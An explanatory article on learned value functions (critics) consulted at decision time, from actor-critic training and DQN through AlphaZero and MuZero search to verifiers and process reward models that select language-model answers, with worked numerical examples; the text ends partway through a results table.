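# Learned value functions consulted at decision time, and whether they are goals

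## What does it mean to keep a critic at runtime?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. Each time the system acts, its surroundings change and it receives a reward. A chess program might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the game ends. A program learning a video game might get the number of points its last action added to the score. Nobody tells the system which action is correct, and a reward often arrives long after the action that led to it, so much of the difficulty is in working out which earlier actions were responsible.

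Many of these systems learn a policy and a value function together. The policy maps a situation to an action or to probabilities over actions, and the value function estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. Engineers call a learned value function a critic when they use it to judge situations or actions, and they call the policy the actor. After training, the policy can run without the critic, and chatbot developers have usually deployed it that way. A runtime critic is one whose output the trained system still uses while choosing what to do. DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero use theirs at every move.

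### Rewards, returns and values

The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step on, usually with later rewards counting for less. If r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ the reward for the one after it, and so on, then the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a robot is at a junction in a maze. If it turns left, it must take two further steps, and the last gives a reward of 1. If it turns right, it must take four further steps, and the last gives a reward of 2. There are no other rewards in the maze. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left path has a return of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 and the right path has a return of 0.9⁴ × 2, or about 1.31, so right is better. With a discount factor below about 0.71, left is better because the two extra steps of discounting outweigh the larger reward.

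A value function gives an expected return, either from a situation s, written V(s), or from taking action a in s and continuing from there, written Q(s, a). At the junction, Q is 0.81 for left and 1.31 for right. V there depends on which way the robot will turn. It is 1.31 for a robot that always turns right and 1.06, the average of the two Q values, for one that tosses a coin. So a value is a prediction about both the maze and the robot's own later behaviour.

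The same holds for language models, where the situation is the prompt plus the answer so far, and each action adds a token (a word or piece of a word). *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the critic predicts the return the current policy can expect from a partly written answer. Training must keep refitting the critic because the policy keeps changing. The reward model, a separate network that grades the finished text, normally stays fixed during training.

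### What the critic does during training

An actor-critic method uses the critic to decide how strongly to reinforce each action. The robot acts, collects a return, and compares it with what the critic predicted. The difference is the advantage:

A = G − V(s)

The policy's adjustable numbers, θ, then move by a step size α times the advantage, in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely:

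change in θ = α × A × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy gave to the action, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to raise that probability. A positive advantage makes the action more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the robot starts by turning left or right with equal probability, and its critic correctly predicts a return of 1.06 at the junction. A right turn returns 1.31, an advantage of +0.25, and a left turn returns 0.81, an advantage of −0.25. If a single number h sets the probability of turning right, as 1/(1 + e^(−h)), and the step size is 1, then either turn raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.53. Without the critic, the raw return would replace the advantage in the update. A right turn would then raise the probability to 0.66, but a left turn, whose return is also positive, would lower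 it to 0.40. The average change in h is the same with or without the critic, but the critic removes the noise around that average.

In practice the critic often does more than supply a baseline. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the actor-critic algorithm that dominated early training of chatbots on human feedback. PPO can add up the real rewards for a few steps and use the critic's prediction for the rest, which is called bootstrapping. This typically reduces the noise further, but it also lets the critic's errors affect the update. If the critic wrongly values the start of the right corridor at 0.8 instead of 1.46, a right turn looks worse than expected (0.9 × 0.8 − 1.06 = −0.34), and training pushes the robot towards the worse path, an effect that can persist after the critic is discarded.

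Once training is over, the policy can act without the critic. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) observed in *Don't throw away your value model!* that most people who train language models with PPO deploy only the policy, and either never save the critic or never release it. Yang, Mishani and colleagues (2025) report in *Parallel Heuristic Search as Inference for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Models* that roboticists have had the same habit.

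Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) trains a policy this way without a learned critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. If the robot made four trips from the junction, two each way, the average return would be 1.06 and the advantages would be +0.25 and −0.25, the same as with the critic. (The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which here turns them into +1 and −1.) GRPO assigns credit coarsely, because every token in an answer gets the same advantage regardless of how much it contributed. If all the answers in a group get the same score, the policy learns nothing from them.

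Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers largely gave up critics after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did well with GRPO, though interest has since revived. Their own comparison, over more than 1,200 training runs, suggests the choice is a matter of efficiency. PPO generally did better when each update used few samples. GRPO caught up as the batches grew, but needed larger batches on longer tasks. On short mathematics problems, it took 256 answers per update to match a version of PPO that relied only lightly on its critic. On long tasks in a computer terminal it took 2,048, though that result rests on a single training run for each method.

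In the mathematics runs of those experiments, the critic saw the reference answer and a worked solution, but the policy did not. This is legitimate during training and improves the critic's predictions. But nobody has a reference answer to give the critic when a user asks a new question, so a critic built this way cannot work unchanged after deployment.

### Three robots at the junction

Put three trained robots at the junction. All of them turn right.

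One robot is a pure actor that takes the junction as input and outputs "right". Its computation need not contain 0.81 or 1.31 anywhere, since those numbers were needed only during training. Another robot has no separate actor. It stores a value for each turn, reads 0.81 and 1.31, and chooses the turn with the larger value. The last robot has a model of the maze, a component that predicts what each action leads to. It simulates both corridors, finds a 1 after two further steps and a 2 after four, discounts them, and picks the better path.

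The robots respond differently to changes. Suppose the reward at the end of the right corridor drops from 2 to 0.5, so that the path is worth only 0.33. The actor still turns right. So does the robot with stored values, until enough new trips have lowered its value for the right turn below 0.81. The robot with the model turns left at once, provided that its model includes the new reward. Suppose instead that the maze keeps its original reward, but we overwrite the stored 1.31 with 0.5. Only the robot that compares stored values changes course. A system reads its critic at runtime if changing the learned evaluation can change its choice while the policy and the world stay the same.

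An agent can also combine looking ahead with reading stored values. A robot could simulate one step into each corridor, read V there (0.90 on the left, 1.46 on the right), discount once, and get the same 0.81 and 1.31 without simulating the rest. AlphaZero and MuZero do something like this across a tree of possible moves, using the policy's probabilities to help decide which branches to examine first.

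### Sorting systems by what they read

The table sorts the main designs by what they consult at the moment of choice.

| System | Learned critic in training? | What it reads when choosing | Lookahead when choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, as usually deployed | Yes | The policy | None |
| GRPO | No | The policy | None |
| DQN | Yes | A Q-value for each action | None |
| AlphaZero | Yes | The policy and values of positions in a search | Uses the known rules of the game |
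| MuZero | Yes | The policy and values of positions in a search | Uses a learned model |
| Language model with a learned verifier | Varies | The policy, then a score for each candidate answer | None; it writes the candidates out in full |

DQN, short for Deep Q-Network, is the case most likely to cause confusion. It is the 2015 system that reached human-level play on Atari video games, working from the pixels on the screen. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives a plain account of it. The network estimates Q for each joystick action, and the system takes the action with the highest estimate. Learning consists of moving each estimate in the direction of an error,

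R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation. Credit for a reward thereby travels backwards, one step at a time. Suppose all the estimates at the junction start at zero and each update corrects the whole error. The first trip down the right corridor changes only the value of the final step, to 2. The next trip gives the step before it 1.8, and the junction's own entry reaches 1.31 on the fifth trip. The shorter left corridor needs three. A robot that had made four trips down each would therefore hold 0.81 for left and 0 for right, and would turn left. Its choices follow the stored estimates, including when those estimates lag behind the facts.

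A model-free system has no model that predicts what its actions lead to, but it may still need a critic, or learned evaluation, at runtime. Researchers class both DQN and PPO as model-free. DQN cannot choose an action without the learned values from its Q-network, whereas a PPO policy can still act if its critic is removed after training.

Training doesn't determine a system's place in the table either. Keeping the critic is a decision about deployment, so two systems with identical networks can sit in different rows. Liu and colleagues kept the critics from language models they had trained with PPO and used them to guide a search over possible next words. In one example, the task was to continue "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one" in a positive tone. The policy alone favoured "bad" as the next word, but when it searched with its own critic, it favoured "person". Yang and colleagues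 did much the same for a robot arm, without retraining either network. The actor proposed movements and the critic estimated the remaining cost of each, so that the search could explore the options with the lowest estimates first.

A runtime critic need not have helped train the policy. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a programming agent whose policy learned by imitating recorded attempts at tasks, with no advantage in the update. A separate network learned to predict Q for each of the agent's turns in order to guide a search after training, when a critic is usually no longer used.

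### Planning at decision time and in the background

Systems that do have a model can use it either when they choose an action or beforehand. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe decision-time planning as a computation that selects one action for the current situation. The system runs its model forward from its current state, computes local values, acts, and usually discards the values. In background planning, the system uses simulated experience to keep improving a stored value estimate before it is needed, often for situations far from the current one. When it has to act, it looks up the result.

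The robot that simulates both corridors when it reaches the junction is planning at decision time. A second robot that simulates them in its model overnight, and stores the values 0.81 and 1.31, has planned in the background. At the junction, the second robot chooses the same way DQN does, by reading the two numbers and taking the larger. So a system can be model-based and read a critic at runtime, yet do no lookahead when it chooses.

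A system can also plan at decision time without a runtime critic, so knowing that it plans does not settle whether it has one. Some of the decision-time planners that Alver and Precup discuss simulate whole runs under a fixed policy and add up the rewards, which requires no learned value function. Others search part of the way and use stored value estimates for the rest. MuZero is one of these, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it among the notable decision-time planners.

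These categories describe the parts engineers build and how they connect them. It is harder to establish what a network does internally. The usual definition of decision-time planning in reinforcement learning requires an explicit model of the world, but *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a broader definition that does not. Under that definition, a policy trained without an explicit model could still plan inside its own layers. In the table, "a policy alone" therefore means that no separate evaluator is attached, whatever the policy itself has learned to compute.

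It remains unclear whether a critic that a system reads at runtime becomes an explicit goal or stays an estimate of how things will turn out. An explicitly encoded goal is an identifiable internal state or part that specifies what a system pursues and thereby steers its choices. The robot's stored value of 1.31 is easy to identify, and overwriting it sends the robot down the other corridor, as one might expect of a goal. But 1.31 is also a prediction of discounted reward, and what happens in the maze can show that it is wrong, which makes it seem more like a belief. Butlin ties having a goal to a certain kind of learning history, and on that approach, how the robot learned to turn right may matter more than which numbers it reads when it turns.

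## How do AlphaZero and MuZero use learned values to choose a move?

The robot at the junction reads two stored values and takes the larger. AlphaZero, a 2017 program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), uses its critic to evaluate positions hundreds of times before each move, mostly positions several moves ahead of the current one. It then plays the move that its search examined most often, so the critic affects the choice by steering the search.

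AlphaZero's ancestor AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned its policy partly from human games. It judged positions with a value network and also by playing them out quickly to the end. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, dropped both the human games and the quick playouts. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play against itself and used one network with two outputs:

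(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position, p is a list of probabilities for the possible moves, and v is the critic's estimate of the result for the player to move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to games with draws and named it AlphaZero. AlphaZero's v is an expected result, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A v of 0 can therefore mean either a near-certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing, and the search treats the two alike.

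### One decision, step by step

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The root of the tree is the current position, and each branch is a legal move leading to another position. For each branch, the search stores n, the number of times it has taken the branch; Q, the average of the evaluations it has collected beyond the branch; and P, the policy prior, which is the probability the policy gave to the move. The search repeats a short cycle called a simulation.

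1. Selection. Starting at the root, the search follows the branch with the highest total of Q and an exploration bonus:

   Q + k × P × √N / (1 + n)

N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The bonus is large for moves with a high policy probability and few visits. The search applies the same rule at each position until it reaches one it has not yet evaluated, called a leaf.

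2. Expansion and evaluation. The network takes the leaf position and returns p and v. The search adds the leaf's legal moves to the tree, with their probabilities from p and with n and Q at zero. If the game is over at the leaf, the rules supply the result and the search uses that instead of v.

3. Backup. The search goes back up the path to the root. At each branch it adds 1 to n and recalculates Q as the average of all the evaluations so far, counting what is good for one player as bad for the other.

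AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations per move in training, and AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600, which took about 0.4 seconds. After the search, the program plays the move with the most visits if it is in competition. In training it sometimes plays other moves, with probability proportional to their visits, so that the games vary. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the root, which gives every move some chance of being explored.

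Choosing by visits makes one mistakenly high evaluation less likely to decide the move, because a move collects many visits only if its Q stays high as the search keeps returning to it. The values directly determine when AlphaGo Zero resigns, which it does when its value for the position and for its best move both fall below a threshold. Silver and colleagues had the program play some hopeless-looking games to the end, and set the threshold to keep the share it could still have won below 5%.

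### One reading of the critic redirects the search

Suppose k is 1 and the search has made ten visits from the current position, six to move A and four to move B. It has not tried a third move, C. The policy gave A a probability of 0.2, B 0.7 and C 0.1.

| | Q | P | n | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before the reading | 0.50 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.090 | 0.590 |
| B, before the reading | 0.30 | 0.7 | 4 | 0.443 | 0.743 |
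| A, after the reading | 0.50 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.095 | 0.595 |
| B, after the reading | 0.20 | 0.7 | 5 | 0.387 | 0.587 |

A has the better average, but B has the higher total because the policy favours it, so the search examines B. It follows B to a new leaf, where the critic returns −0.2 from the viewpoint of the player choosing between A and B. B's average falls to (4 × 0.30 − 0.2)/5 = 0.20 and its total to 0.587. A's total has meanwhile crept up to 0.595, because the bonus grows with N. The search examines A next. (C never comes close, with a total of about 0.33.)

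B's total would have fallen somewhat whatever the critic returned, because every visit shrinks the bonus. But if the critic had returned 0.3, B's total would have been 0.687 and the search would have chosen B again, as it would have for any value above about −0.16. The rules, the position and the policy prior are the same in each case, so the difference comes from the critic alone. If the leaf had been a finished game that this player had lost, the rules would have supplied a value of −1 and B's average would have dropped to 0.04.

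Each value estimate in AlphaZero's search influences which position the search evaluates next. AlphaZero chooses its move using the final visit counts, which reflect hundreds of these estimates, so a single estimate rarely determines the move.

### What training matches each output to

The network learns from the program's games against itself. For each position in those games, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

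l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the final result of the game for the player to move, and π is the list of probabilities that the search produced from its visit counts. The last term discourages large parameters and has nothing to do with the game; AlphaGo Zero set c to 0.0001.

Minimising the first term moves v towards the result. If v was 0.6, the term is 0.16 after a win, 0.36 after a draw and 2.56 after a loss. Over many games, the term is lowest on average when v equals the average result from such positions. Both players in those games chose their moves by search, so v depends on the program's own later play, as the robot's V did at the junction.

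The second term trains the policy p to match the proportion of search visits each move received. Suppose the search ends with 91% of its visits on A, 8% on B and 1% on C, while p gave them probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The term is then 1.52, and it would fall to 0.33 if p matched the visits. Training therefore raises A's probability, so the next search from a similar position favours A from the start instead of after hundreds of simulations.

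A becomes the policy's target because the search visited it most, largely because of the values the critic returned. Game results affect the policy only indirectly, through the critic they trained earlier and through any simulations that reached the end of a game. AlphaZero runs this loop slightly differently from AlphaGo Zero. It keeps updating a single network, whereas AlphaGo Zero generated games with its best network so far and replaced it only when a new one won more than 55% of the games in a test match.

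### How the prior and the values share the decision

DeepMind's selection rule began as a heuristic. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a 2025 paper on such rules, points out that its bonus grows with √N, where the standard rule from the theory of exploration has the much slower √(log N). A justification came later. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, proved that the shares of visits track the solution to a definite problem, which is to choose the shares y that maximise

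Σ y(a) × Q(a) − λ × KL(P, y)

The sum is the average value of the moves, weighted by their shares. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the shares have moved from the prior P. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the prior and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

Suppose the averages in the example stay fixed at 0.50 for A, 0.20 for B and 0 for C. The prior alone would give A 20% and B 70%. The best compromise gives A 53% and B 43% after 11 simulations, and A 91% and B 8% after 800. The prior has a large influence at first, but this shrinks with more simulations until the values determine the percentages almost entirely.

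*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the compromise as the point at which Q plus the bonus is the same for every move. The search always picks the move with the highest total, and each visit shrinks that move's bonus, so the totals tend to level out. In the example, after 11 simulations, the totals would be equal at 0.589, and the actual totals for A and B are already close to that, at 0.595 and 0.587.

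The prior's influence never fades completely, because a real search stops. If the best total stays near 0.5, a move with a prior below about 0.018 will get no visits in 800 simulations. However good the move is, its Q stays at zero and the critic never evaluates anything beyond it. Grill and colleagues note that the omission can also carry over into training, because the next policy learns from the visit counts. They found that computing the compromise exactly, and using it in place of the counts, beat the original method in several domains, especially when the search was short. When the search discovers a good position late, the exact solution changes at once, but the counts need many more visits to reflect it.

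The narrowing also does much to keep the search's computation manageable. In the AlphaZero experiments, the program examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and the conventional engine Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest.

### MuZero learns its own model

AlphaZero needs a simulator with the exact rules, and many tasks do not come with one. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator with learned functions. MuZero has three:

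- The representation function, s = h(observations), turns the recent screen images or board positions into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
- The dynamics function, (r, s′) = g(s, a), takes a hidden state and an imagined action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function, (p, v) = f(s), returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does, but from a hidden state.

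MuZero calls h once, on the real situation, and then searches by applying g and f again and again. The selection rule is almost the same as before. The backup changes because rewards may arrive along the way. Suppose a simulation in an Atari game predicts rewards of 0, 10 and 0 over three actions, and the critic values the last hidden state at 50. With MuZero's discount of 0.997, the evaluation passed back to the root is

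0.997 × 10 + 0.997³ × 50 ≈ 59.5

and most of it comes from the critic. Game scores can be any size, so before selection MuZero rescales the averages to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest found in the tree so far. As a result, doubling every predicted reward and value would leave its choices unchanged.

In training, MuZero takes a stretch of a real game, encodes the first observation, and then applies g with the actions that the player actually took for the next five steps. The loss adds up errors over the starting point and those five steps:

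l = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

MuZero trains its reward prediction to match the reward actually received, and it again trains its policy to match the search's visit shares. In board games, it trains its value prediction to match the final result. In Atari games, which can run for half an hour, it bootstraps by training the value prediction to match the discounted reward over the next ten steps plus the search's value estimate at the tenth.

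This loss doesn't compare the hidden state with the real board or screen, so the hidden state need not contain enough information to redraw them. Two boards could share a hidden state if they led to the same rewards, values and policies. Researchers call a model value-equivalent when planning with it gives the right values, even if it leaves out other information.

The two programs also differ at the end of a game. When AlphaZero's search reaches checkmate, the simulator stops and supplies the official result. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in an appendix that MuZero's search has no special treatment for finished positions. It always uses the network's value and can continue past the end of the game. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network should keep predicting the same result however far the search continues. Training for board games also leaves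 out the reward prediction error. A checkmate therefore counts as a win inside MuZero's search only because the network has learned to give it a value near 1.

| | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| What a move leads to | Exact simulator | Learned dynamics function |
| Legal moves | From the rules, throughout the tree | From the rules at the root only |
| End of a game inside the search | Official result, from the simulator | Learned value |
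| Rewards along the way | None | None in board games; learned predictions in Atari |
| Learned value | Trained on final results | Trained on final results in board games, on ten steps of reward plus a later estimate in Atari |
| Policy prior | Trained on visit shares | Trained on visit shares |

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, without the rules to plan with.

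### What MuZero's model turned out to contain

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero together with a decoder, an extra network that turns hidden states back into pictures. In Go on a small board and in Gomoku (five in a row), the pictures stayed accurate for several imagined moves but had blurred by the twentieth. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball in Pong blurred sooner. These were small networks, and training with the decoder encouraged them to keep visual detail, so an ordinary MuZero may keep less.

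They also examined simulations that continued past the end of a game. In one Gomoku search, Black completed five in a row and the simulation continued until White had five as well, but the value still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the values stayed accurate for about ten imagined moves beyond the end and then deteriorated. The training scheme is designed to make the network carry the result forward indefinitely. In Gomoku at least, the network learned to do this, but only for a limited number of moves.

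*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's model is value-equivalent in practice. The researchers trained MuZero on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and on the Atari game Breakout. When actions followed MuZero's own policy, the model predicted rewards well for a step or two and less well further ahead. Its predictions were worst for sequences of actions that MuZero was unlikely to take and so had rarely seen.

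Because of that weakness, the policy prior in MuZero does more than save time, as it does in AlphaZero. It also keeps the search away from places where the model's predictions are poor. To test the model alone, He and colleagues replaced the critic's evaluations with random play inside the model, then compared a search using the learned prior with one using equal priors for all actions. With equal priors, the search failed completely at landing the spacecraft and at Breakout. When they measured the errors directly, on the pole-balancing task, the errors were smaller in simulations that followed the learned prior, because it kept them among familiar actions.

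### Descendants that search for proofs

Several recent theorem provers use the same kind of search. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) introduced one of them, AlphaProof, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. AlphaProof is a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. A position in this search is a list of statements still to prove, and a move is a tactic, a command that performs one proof step. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that a value near 0 means the proof is almost finished, and a large negative value means that much work remains or the attempt has reached a dead end. The critic therefore estimates the work left, whereas AlphaZero's estimates the result of a game.

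*NanoProof* (2026) describes an open system that closely follows AlphaProof's search. Its reward is minus the depth of the finished proof, so seven tactics in a single chain would score −7. If the first tactic instead split the problem in two, the next two split each half again, and the last four solved the resulting parts, the score would be −3. In *Reap* (2026), another AlphaProof-style prover, the value estimates how much search remains. When a tactic splits a problem, every part needs a proof, so the search takes the lowest value among the unsolved parts. Parts valued at −3 and −8 give −8, because an average would understate the difficulty of the second part.

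The critic in these systems doesn't have to be a separate network. *Aristotle* (2025) reports using one model, with nearly the same prompt, both to propose tactics and to compute the value that guides the search.

In proof search, the learned value also measures something different from the final check. Lean accepts valid proofs whether they are long or short, but NanoProof's reward favours short ones, so a critic trained on it steers the search towards short proofs even though Lean doesn't require them. Bad values also have different consequences in NanoProof than in AlphaZero. NanoProof runs one search for each theorem and doesn't commit to any step until it has a complete proof, so a bad value can waste time or cause the search to miss a proof, but it can't make Lean accept an invalid one. AlphaZero has to commit to a move based on its estimates, and its opponent can exploit a bad move.

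### Three places where a goal could sit

If AlphaZero has winning as a goal, three parts of the program are candidates for where it sits.

The terminal score is the closest thing to a definition of winning. It comes from the rules, and training cannot change it. But the search uses it only in simulations that reach the end of a game, and from an opening position none may get that far. Suppose someone reversed the score in a trained AlphaZero's simulator, so that wins counted −1, and left the network unchanged. The program would presumably still play strong openings, and start to avoid delivering checkmate only once its simulations could reach it. The same change would make no difference to a trained MuZero playing chess, because its search never uses the official result.

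The learned value supplies most of the evaluations in AlphaZero's search and all of them in MuZero's board-game search. As with the robot's stored 1.31, changing this value can change the move the program chooses. But the value is also a prediction that can be wrong, so a position with a value of 0.9 may still be lost.

The policy prior is a set of probabilities over moves, not a prediction of results. It reflects which moves earlier searches favoured, and it affects which positions the critic evaluates. The prior matters less in a longer search. In the example, the prior favours B, but a long search with those averages would choose A. With a single simulation, MuZero chooses its move from the policy alone, without using the critic.

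Successful training makes the score, the learned value and the prior agree, because the value is trained on the score and the prior is trained on the results of searches that use the value. Watching the program win ordinary games therefore won't show which of the three is responsible. To find out, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other two fixed.

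## How do verifiers and process reward models choose a language model's answer?

A critic can rate text much as AlphaZero's critic rates board positions. A language model writes several answers to a question, or several ways of continuing an answer. The critic rates them, and the system keeps the highest-rated ones. Engineers call the critic a verifier if it rates finished answers and a process reward model (PRM) if it rates the steps along the way.

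### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-n is a short rule: sample n answers to the same question, score each one, and return the answer with the highest score. Suppose each sample is right 30% of the time and the verifier is perfect, meaning that it scores every right answer above every wrong one. The system then fails only if all n samples are wrong, so its chance of returning a right answer is

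1 − 0.7ⁿ

That is 51% with two samples, 76% with four and 94% with eight. The language model itself is no better than before.

The 94% also assumes that every question is equally hard. If the model always solved 30% of questions and never solved the rest, eight samples would still give 30%. Real models fall between these extremes. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested several on four high-school mathematics competitions. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its medium setting, averaged 41.0% with one attempt. At least one of eight attempts was right on 70.3% of the problems, so even a perfect verifier could not have scored higher than that. If every attempt at every problem had had a 41% chance of being right, that figure would have been 98.5%.

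Real verifiers make mistakes. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The system returns an accepted answer at random, or any answer if the verifier accepts none. With eight samples, it is right about 77% of the time. More samples can't raise this above 79%, because only 79% of the answers the verifier accepts are right.

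A system can also choose without a critic, by majority vote, returning the final answer that the most samples agree on. A weighted vote combines this with best-of-n by adding up the scores of the samples behind each answer. If one sample gives 12 with a score of 0.9, and three give 15 with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, best-of-n returns 12, while the weighted vote returns 15, by 1.3 to 0.9. The weighted vote would also return 12 if the scores for 15 were 0.2 each. Wang and colleagues found that weighted voting beat best-of-n at every number of samples they tried. A vote limits the effect of one mistakenly high score, much as AlphaZero's visit counts do.

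### Scoring unfinished answers

Best-of-n spends as much computation on a hopeless answer as on a good one, since the verifier sees it only at the end. Beam search scores partial answers and drops the weak ones. Suppose the system keeps two partial answers, A and B, and extends each in two ways:

| Partial answer | Score of first extension | Score of second extension |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.35 |
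| B | 0.61 | 0.48 |

Beam search keeps the two best extensions, with scores of 0.61 and 0.48, and repeats the process from there. Both come from B, so the search drops A and anything it might have led to. Beam search can't return to A later, whereas AlphaZero's search can return to a move it has rarely explored, because the move stays in the tree and its exploration bonus grows. Engineers sometimes run several smaller beam searches side by side so that one bad score can't remove an idea from all of them.

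Value-guided search uses a value function as the scorer. Liu and colleagues searched with a PPO critic one token at a time, whereas Wang and colleagues extended each partial answer by a block of 4,096 tokens, several pages of reasoning, and finished with a weighted vote. Shorter blocks gave worse results. The system runs the critic only once per block, so scoring adds far less than 1% to the compute used to generate the text.

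### Three things a score can mean

A score of 0.8 on a piece of reasoning could mean that the answer is probably correct, that the latest step is probably valid, or that the model has an 80% chance of success if it continues from here. These three probabilities can differ widely. Suppose the model is asked for 17 × 24, which is 408, and has written one of three drafts.

| Draft | Is the latest step valid? | Chance of success from here | Is the answer correct? |
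|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll add up 24 copies of 17. 17 + 17 = 34" | Yes | 0.32 | No answer yet |
| "17 × 20 = 340. 17 × 4 = 58" | No | 0.80 | No answer yet |
| "17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58, so the answer is 408" | No | 1 | Yes |

The first draft contains no mistakes but leaves 22 additions to do. If the model gets each one wrong 5% of the time and never corrects its errors, its chance of finishing correctly is 0.95²², or about 0.32. The second draft gets 17 × 4 wrong (it should be 68), but in this case the model usually checks its work and corrects such mistakes 80% of the time. The third draft contains two mistakes that cancel out.

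Only the chance of success is a value function in the strict sense. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the expected return from a partial answer is the probability that the model will go on to get it right. Like the robot's V at the junction, this probability depends on what the policy will do next, whereas the validity of a step such as 17 + 17 = 34 does not. If a model that never made addition mistakes continued the same first draft, the draft's value would be 1 instead of 0.32.

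Once an answer is complete, its chance of success is the probability that it is correct. Value-guided search can therefore use one value model to guide the writing of answers and then to weight their votes.

A step score plays a different role if training uses it as a reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) formally distinguishes outcome rewards from step rewards. An outcome reward arrives with the last token, and the reward is zero until then. Step rewards arrive at the end of every step, and the return is their sum. A step score used this way is one term in the total that a value function predicts. If every valid step received a reward of 1, a correct answer with ten valid steps would have twice the return of a correct answer with five.

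The names are a poor guide to what a score means, since "process reward model" can refer to a model that scores whether steps are valid or to one that predicts success. Some systems deliberately combine these meanings. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes AlphaLLM, whose search ranks partial answers by a weighted sum of a value estimate, a step score and an outcome score. The total has no simple interpretation as a probability.

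### How training fixes the meaning

The most direct way to train a scorer to recognize valid steps is with human labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou et al., 2026) describes the best-known collection, PRM800K, in which people judged the steps of mathematical solutions one by one and stopped at the first error. A process reward model (PRM) trained on these labels learns to predict whether a person would accept each step. Human labels are expensive, so some developers have another language model judge the steps.

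Another method labels steps using sampled completions. For a PRM called Math-Shepherd, a model finished the solution several times from each step, and the developers checked how often it reached the right final answer. If six of eight completions succeed, the estimated chance of success is 0.75. Gan and colleagues describe this as estimating whether the step is correct. Wang and colleagues call Math-Shepherd a step-level value model, which is more accurate because Math-Shepherd would give the first draft above a low score even though the draft contains no error.

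The cheapest method labels only the final result and applies that label to everything before it. This sounds too crude to teach a model about individual steps, but it works because training includes many solutions with similar beginnings and different endings. Suppose a beginning leads to a right answer three times out of four. If the scorer gives it a probability p, the average loss is

−(0.75 × ln p + 0.25 × ln(1 − p))

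which is lowest when p is 0.75. The scorer therefore learns the chance of success although nobody labelled any step with one.

To train their value model, Wang and colleagues collected 14 attempts at each of about 50,000 mathematics problems from DeepSeek models of four sizes, and cut each attempt at four random points. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote a new ending from each cut. They labelled each ending as correct, incorrect or too long to finish, and the value is the probability of "correct". After removing problems that the small model never solved, they had 2.5 million examples from about 45,000 problems. They didn't have to define a step, which the developers of DeepSeek-R1 had found hard to do for general reasoning.

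The resulting value estimates the chance that this small model would succeed if it continued alone. When the system uses the value to guide a model with 14 billion parameters, the estimate still describes a different, weaker policy. Even when the system guides the small model, the estimate leaves out the search, which will keep discarding bad blocks and so should do better than the model alone. AlphaZero's critic has less of this problem because it is trained on games played with search.

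### What value-guided search gains

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model enough computation for 256 answers per problem.

| How the system chose its answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | 19.4% |
| Majority vote | 39.7% |
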